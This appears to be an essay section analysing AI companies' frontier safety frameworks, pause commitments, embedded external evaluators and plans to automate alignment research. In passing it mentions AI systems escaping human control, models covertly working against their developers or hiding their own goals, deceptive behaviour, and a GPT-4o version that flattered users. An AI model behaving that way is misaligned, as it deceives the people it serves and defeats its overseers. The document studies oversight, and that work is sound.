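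All three frameworks make the company's duties depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances if it leads the field, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, but it must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

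| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust if marginal risk is central | Chief executive or someone he appoints | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | Alphabet's management and board |
| What a rival's conduct changes | Whether Anthropic must delay a highly capable model | How strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, though they must exceed the rival's | Whether Google adopts some safeguards at all |

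OpenAI's clause is the strictest as written, because it applies only after a rival has acted and it sets a minimum. Google's is the loosest, because it does not specify how many others must adopt a safeguard. Both companies can revise their frameworks as freely as Anthropic can revise its own, so the 2025 wording may change.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds a little outside pressure. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses its obligations under the law in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a breach of the framework that the state enforces. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised this arrangement, saying that the separate document contains no binding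 rules about using models inside the company.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

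Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the software company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the standard alone does not explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, since most used words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had a veto. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic scored 75% on having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

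The scores measure what the companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their criteria come from a risk management framework developed by a team that included one of them, and someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for a young industry would choose different criteria. Still, the finding about discretion is persuasive because anyone can check the wording behind it. It also suggests that most of the frameworks are better at organising a company's own work than at letting outsiders hold the company to account.

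The study appeared in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should commit a company to pausing when it cannot put adequate controls in place. Anthropic would probably score lower on that criterion now, although its new reports and external reviews might make up some of the difference.

### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic modeled its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use when handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, required a set of safeguards. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models of the level below.

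Anthropic relaxed several details over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that one round of tests was three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting ASL-3 into effect, it decided that its ASL-3 security did not need to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk.

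The main promise stayed the same through all of these changes. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If required safeguards were missing, Anthropic would use temporary measures that offered the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model or, in the case of a security problem, delete its weights.

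The promise had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

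### The rewrite of February 2026

Since Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has published two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated-research threshold, its own list contains the central records, security research and alignment checks. The industry list is much more demanding. It includes a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also suggests that the industry adopt roughly "Security Level 4", the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand capable state hackers. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

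Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is more informative than a statement that a model has passed its tests, but the conclusions depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff mean by such phrases.

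The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic has already postponed the first phase of its security research from May to September 2026 to concentrate on improving ordinary defences. After completing its first data retention goal, it decided not to set a new one because it thought internal processes would be enough. These look like reasonable management decisions, but they also show how easily Anthropic can change a target it set for itself.

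GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an initial reaction to the rewrite as "rather negative", but emphasises that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, and says many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and some had concluded that such promises were worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it broke no rule. But the critics are right that the promise was worthless, because a promise to stop matters only when stopping becomes expensive.

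### When Anthropic must delay

*TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The table shows how these two conditions apply to the policy's requirements. The rule covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Does Anthropic have a clear lead? | Is the risk of catastrophe significant? | Does the policy require a delay? |
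|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or loses its lead |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No, unless all the rivals with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic does not match them |
| No | No | No, with the same exception |

Anthropic itself judges whether each condition is met. To establish that it leads, it needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a similar model, but its rivals keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. The policy does not define a "significant" lead, and Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so rows one and two may describe a situation that seldom occurs.

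The rule is somewhat tougher on risk than *TIME*'s summary suggests. Once Anthropic accepts that it leads, it has to make a strong argument that it has contained the danger, and nobody has to show that the danger is significant. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that argument is good enough.

The exception in rows three and four works like a conditional agreement by Anthropic to match rivals that can show they are careful. It could discourage a race if the companies made their safeguards easy to verify. However, the condition covers every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one, so one careless company can free Anthropic from the agreement. The new policy usually requires a case for delay instead of the case for going ahead that the old policy required.

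It is unclear whether the delay rule now applies. In November Anthropic declared that its overall progress met the automated-research threshold, but maintained that Mythos 5.2 did not. The rule also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its expectations about future models might be enough to trigger it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the determination implied.

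### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, and the world might be less safe as a result.

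This reasoning was available in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors, and its early exceptions show that it had thought about reckless ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by someone who worked on the idea, gives one reason for making the promises anyway. If political will was strong, the hope was that governments would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. If it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Readers of the post on LessWrong disagreed about whether the promise to delay had always depended on rivals. One pointed out that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed "escape clauses". Another thought it would be strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when others did not delay.

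Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But the next threshold was now closer. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. The 2025 version also had a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration, which required stronger security than ASL-3. The definitions have since changed, but the declaration of November 2026 would probably have triggered that requirement or something close to it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic dropped the promise because it was about to become binding, since people often examine a rule carefully only when it starts to matter. Still, the old exceptions already covered a rival that behaved recklessly, so the rewrite mainly adds freedom to continue when a rival might behave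 recklessly.

The collective action argument is strongest for misuse. A criminal will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards at one company do little if an equally capable model elsewhere has none. Theft is much the same, since a state can steal from the company with the worst security.

The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each company's own system is a separate source of danger. If four companies each run an independent 5% risk that their AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If one company stops and the other three carry on as before, the chance falls to about 14.3%. Anthropic could reply that a pause only postpones its own risk, and that its rivals would be less safe without its research and influence. That may be true, but it relies on the disputed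 premise that a careful company reduces other companies' risk by more than it adds. The automated-research threshold, where the promise to stop would have mattered most, mainly concerns loss of control.

Without limits, the argument would also justify too much, because any developer that thinks itself more careful than the others could use it to excuse going ahead at any level of absolute risk, as long as rivals were worse. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small, and to report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. These promises only require disclosure, so a company could keep them while the danger grew.

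Anthropic has since shown that it considers some delays worthwhile even if it makes them alone. It postponed its next training run by six weeks, giving it time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. These gains do not depend on what rivals do. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is finished. It accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its registration statement, where a false statement carries legal risk. The collective action argument is therefore much stronger against an indefinite pause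 than against a short delay with a specific purpose.

### Sounding the alarm

Thresholds measure what a model can do, and none is triggered by evidence that nobody can make such a model safe. *Core views on AI safety* describes three scenarios, in which alignment is easy, hard but solvable, or impossible, and Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" in the third. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that a world where alignment is impossible might look like one where it is easy until very powerful systems existed.

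Amodei's promise of November 2026 goes further in one respect, since he said that Anthropic itself would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. But neither promise comes with a procedure. Anthropic has not said what evidence would count, who would have to raise the question, or who outside the company could insist on an answer. A company that makes progress on small problems every month can always find a reason to hope that it will solve the large one too.

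Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody can list in advance every kind of evidence that a problem is unsolvable, and that it abandoned fixed tests partly because they became outdated. But it could still name a few findings that would require a formal review, such as repeated failure to remove deceptive behaviour from a model, and let the trust or an outside evaluator call for one. The closest thing in its current policy is the requirement that Anthropic explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Honestly concluding that they don't would amount to sounding the alarm, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve that conclusion, and Anthropic has not committed to stopping if they did.

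## The race to the top, or how one company is meant to change the others

Anthropic's safety framework restrains only Anthropic, but the company's case for working at the frontier also relies on making its rivals safer. Amodei calls this process a race to the top. The term *s* in the earlier break-even formula is the amount by which a careful company's influence lowers its rivals' risk. In that example, this influence added nearly half as much benefit as the company's own care. If the influence is weak, the case for building loses a good part of its support.

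### Recruits, customers and published methods

Amodei gave his fullest account of the race to the top in November 2026. In that account, Anthropic publishes its technical safety methods, and other companies can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and companies that lose those people want to match the practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public oversee the whole industry.

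Amodei says the most about how recruiting influences other companies. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and he writes that many joined because the company was known for some good practice, which he calls X. He asks everyone who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few people do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it comes from many separate, uncoordinated decisions, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

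Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but he also has an interest in believing it. He does not give an example of X or say how often rivals that showed interest changed anything. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. A rival that copies a safeguard for a mistaken reason still has the safeguard, but may drop it after noticing that few recruits ask about it.

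Amodei distinguishes the race to the top from a contest in which a careful company tries to finish before a careless one. A company that wants to build safe AI first has to stay ahead, so it has a reason to keep its best methods secret, whereas a company that wants to lead by example succeeds when its rivals copy its methods and it is no longer unusually careful. CA23 attributes the first strategy to Anthropic, saying that it plans to use a lead to build superintelligence and secure the world. Amodei's published strategy is the second, which could in principle work for a company with no lead.

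Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leader, which can "pull others upward with more force", and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He calls this "a real tension" and thinks Anthropic has handled it imperfectly but well enough. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one on safety, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade-off, since Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place. They disagree partly about how much influence a company loses by slipping from first to second, which Amodei does not estimate.

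### A game with two companies

A simple invented game helps show which practices would spread in this way. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a safeguard that costs 3. If outsiders can see the safeguard and only one company has it, recruits and customers worth 4 move to that company from the other. Otherwise, nobody moves.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see it, and A adopts | A −3, B −3 | A +1, B −4 |
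| Outsiders can see it, and A does not adopt | A −4, B +1 | A 0, B 0 |
| Outsiders cannot see it, and A adopts | A −3, B −3 | A −3, B 0 |
| Outsiders cannot see it, and A does not adopt | A 0, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

With the visible safeguard, if B adopts it, A loses 3 by adopting and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gains 1 by adopting and nothing by refusing. Either way, A is better off by 1 if it adopts. The same is true for B, so both adopt. With the invisible safeguard, a company that adopts loses 3 and gains nothing, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts. A company that values safety for its own sake might still adopt an invisible safeguard, but its rival would have no commercial reason to follow.

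If both companies adopt the visible safeguard, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had, because neither wins recruits or customers from the other. Competition has made them pay for safety, which is what Amodei wants from "market-like forces", but it has also given them a reason to look for something cheaper that outsiders will reward equally. Suppose the safeguard consists of a published policy that costs 1 and difficult work behind it that costs 2. If outsiders see only the policy, a company can publish it, skip the work and collect the same reward.

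Most real safeguards are partly visible. If outsiders have a probability *q* of noticing a company's safeguard, adopting it is worth 4*q* on average. The company gains only if 4*q* is greater than 3, so outsiders must notice more than 75% of the time. Someone who can look inside the company and report back raises *q*, and this is the best argument for outside evaluators within Amodei's strategy.

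The game also suggests that a company loses influence over its rival by falling behind. If it can draw away only 2 from the rival instead of 4, its example will not persuade the rival to spend 3, but it may still persuade the rival to spend 1. Published research can instead lower the rival's cost. If Anthropic publishes a method that cuts that cost from 3 to 1, drawing away 2 is enough. An invisible safeguard still doesn't spread unless it costs nothing or makes the product better. Some safety work does make products better, and OpenAI didn't need a rival's example to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

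The game leaves out the prize for finishing first, which is central to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner may cause a disaster. They found that extra teams and greater hostility between teams can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. A report from inside a company could therefore help if it revealed the company's safeguards, but do harm if it revealed how fast the company was moving.

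Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied how companies might escape such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain little by cheating and lose little if another company cheats. One of their proposals was to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. Askell and Brundage were then at OpenAI, and Askell later joined Anthropic.

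### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the usual example of the race to the top. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic developed the first one with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and published it in September 2023. METR published a more general proposal later that month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024, and Meta with one in February 2025.

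By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia among them. More than half of the twelve announced theirs during 2025.

This order is what one would expect if Anthropic's rivals copied it, but governments had also intervened. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more developers joined later. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit. The promise and its deadline explain Meta's timing, and probably that of several other companies that published in 2025, better than a slow loss of recruits to Anthropic does.

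Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the promise's twenty signatories had not published a framework by December 2025, including all three Chinese companies.

New laws are another possible cause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to write such frameworks, dates from July 2025. California's law followed in September and New York's in December. They came too late to explain the first frameworks, although some companies may have expected them. They better explain why companies will keep their frameworks.

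The other possible causes are partly connected to Anthropic's example. At Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to decide in advance what they would do on reaching them, as Anthropic had already done. Zhang and colleagues also write that the companies' frameworks have informed the binding rules in Europe, California and New York. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its slower rivals mostly by giving officials something to copy. OpenAI's framework is the one Anthropic most likely influenced directly, because it appeared only three months after Anthropic's and before any of these governments had required one. But METR was also promoting the idea, so the dates alone don't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

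The frameworks that other companies adopted were also weaker than Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company about half of Anthropic's score. Anthropic's rivals copied the published policy more readily than the expensive work that should support it.

Earlier promises followed a similar pattern. Research that Bengio and colleagues summarise found that AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on showing where content came from, for example by adding hidden watermarks to AI-generated images, and worst on securing model weights. Anyone who receives an image can check it for a label, but the work of protecting weights happens inside the company, is expensive and is hard to describe without helping thieves.

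Visibility may be only part of the reason. Watermarks are also much cheaper than defences against state hackers, so the companies might have favoured them even if outsiders could see both equally well. And researchers can score only what a company discloses, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Still, the companies seem to have done least on security, where failure would be hardest to reverse because a developer cannot take back stolen weights.

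### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's latest attempt to lead by example is meant to make hidden practices visible. On 12 September 2026, in his first essay on pacing, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He made the commitment without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

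His rivals responded faster than they had to the first safety framework. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomed calls for embedded evaluators and linked to posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Endorsing evaluators did not commit these executives to slowing down.

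The signatories feared that companies would adopt the name without the substance. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depended on the findings. They wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say openly where they disagreed. Three days later GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written by researchers there and elsewhere, recommended that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

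On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adopts a weaker form of the idea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three.

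The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. An "external auditor or evaluator" also does not need the employee-like access that Amodei had promised, so a company could comply while giving much less.

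#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. This seems to conflict with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Accenture may still do competent work, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable report from it.

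The arrangement with METR is much closer to what Amodei had described. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six people had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

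METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic may require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has the top level of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without permission, while those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

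METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon showed how much METR could say in practice. METR explained that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the narrow categories it described in October, though the assessment may have begun under older terms. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

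Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help others go faster, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information gives this some support. But the redactions conflict with the race to the top, which relies partly on Anthropic publishing detailed accounts of risk.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The main sources on the terms are the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than it had proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire,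 an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and conversations much like an employee's, with listed exceptions | Materials and staff agreed separately for each project. No access to the company's internal chat |
| Questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Specified questions about alignment, tests and monitoring |
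| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it but can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence from Apollo. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Main weakness | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment | Short projects, none of which checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments |

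Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level". Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. The three may not be neutral, but the published terms support their main complaint. The projects also fall well short of the continuous assessments that GovAI's researchers recommended.

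OpenAI has some legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several frontier developers would still be an attractive target. Anthropic gave METR's staff company computers, which may be safer than sending material out, and OpenAI could have done the same.

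As with the frameworks, the causes are mixed. Altman's pledge came on the same day as Amodei's commitment and promised to match it, which makes it the clearest known case of one company's example influencing another. But OpenAI had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach in the summer, and by November it was under other pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the AI companies, and in the week of the agreements California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. OpenAI wrote that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

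ITPro took OpenAI's remark as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, which is more than OpenAI wrote. Most likely, Amodei's example led to the promise, while the accord and the threat of legal action had more influence on what OpenAI eventually delivered. The game would lead one to expect this gap between promise and delivery, because Altman's promise was highly visible and easy to make, whereas the details of an evaluator's access are burdensome to grant and few outsiders examine them.

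An embedded evaluator with full access can establish whether a company ran its tests and acted on them, but not what the tests missed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from test results how a model will behave in other settings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo signed with OpenAI, adds that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

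### Slow rivals, low standards and retreats

Competition puts pressure on companies but does not guarantee that any particular one will respond. Meta took 17 months to publish a framework, and two in five of the Seoul signatories had not published one after a year and a half. A company that cares little about its reputation with safety-minded recruits can ignore the race altogether. For misuse, the company with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one, and only a rule that applies to every company sets a minimum.

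Anthropic never called the race to the top sufficient, as its defenders can point out, and Amodei now asks for legislation. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This answers the charge of naivety, but it leaves open whether Anthropic's influence on other companies is large enough to justify the acceleration that Amodei admits comes with being ahead. If safeguards must come mostly from law, Anthropic's example is valuable mainly for showing legislators that a safeguard is practical, and a company can show that without leading the field.

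A practice can also be inadequate even if every company adopts it. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". In the game, the companies adopt whatever outsiders reward, whether or not it reduces risk by much. Recruits and customers can more easily tell which of two companies is more careful than whether either is careful enough. In the embedded-evaluator case, a four-month project with agreed questions could become the standard at every company.

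Retreats can spread in the same way. In the game, if A drops a visible safeguard while outsiders still reward it, B is better off keeping its own. But the reward depends on what outsiders expect, and a company with a reputation for care can change their expectations. If Anthropic explains that a safeguard is impractical, and the recruits and customers who care about it are then worth 2 instead of 4, B saves money by dropping it too.

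Something like this may already have happened to promises about stopping. Anthropic loosened its competitor clause in October 2024, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI and Google had competitor clauses too. The companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, since they face the same competition.

In Seoul in 2024, all the signatories, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger could rise gradually without anyone reacting because there were no clear thresholds. Evaluators' access could erode just as gradually. Now that Anthropic has redacted most of the key evidence from an assessment of its own research, OpenAI could do the same without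 looking worse than the company it promised to match.

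## Using the companies' own AI systems to solve alignment

The companies expect AI systems to do more and more of their alignment research. Outside evaluators can check how a company does this research, but using AI systems for it ties alignment more closely to the companies than any other step in their plans, because a frontier developer has its best systems before anyone else and may never release some of them.

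In these plans, AI takes over alignment work gradually. AI systems start as assistants that write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other models' answers. They then run whole projects, while people choose the questions and review the results. Eventually each generation of AI does most of the work of aligning the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this process as a chain. Agent 0 helps to produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not secretly pursuing its own goals, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to align it. People still have to establish that Agent 0 is trustworthy.

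### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) said that nobody had an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. OpenAI expected such a method to be very hard to find, so it planned to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the system's work. The plan relied on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. As early evidence, OpenAI reported that people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques to help them.

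In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, that the team would then ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence. The team planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect them. It would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Leike joined Anthropic.

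OpenAI kept the idea of using its own AI systems to solve alignment. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says that the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028 "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

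OpenAI's Superalignment team had a fixed share of compute, while the new plan names no share for alignment. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra models for safety reasons. By its own figures, the computing power going to them fell by 59% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI concluded that compute is naturally put to other uses within its research. The lack of a reserved share could matter because those uses need not include alignment.

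### *The Checklist* and Google DeepMind's paper

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described a similar plan in *The Checklist* (2024), though he wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company. He thought Anthropic's top priority, within its safety rules, was perhaps to stay close to the frontier until AI could replace people in all remote jobs, including AI research. Anthropic would then enter a period he called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", in which automated researchers would do much of the remaining alignment research. These systems would not need to be perfectly aligned, because people could roughly follow what they did and would probably catch misbehaviour before it caused a catastrophe. But by the end of this period Anthropic would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment, or an almost equally hard problem whose solution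 would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He doubted that anyone could recover from a major error after that.

Bowman also considered aligning only a research assistant that Anthropic used in-house, under close expert monitoring. He thought this might work but would leave the company in a delicate position, because it would want to release systems this capable widely and fairly soon, both for the good they could do and "to keep ourselves viable as a business". The company's finances therefore help determine what alignment has to achieve in his plan, since a product needs to be safe with far less supervision than an in-house assistant.

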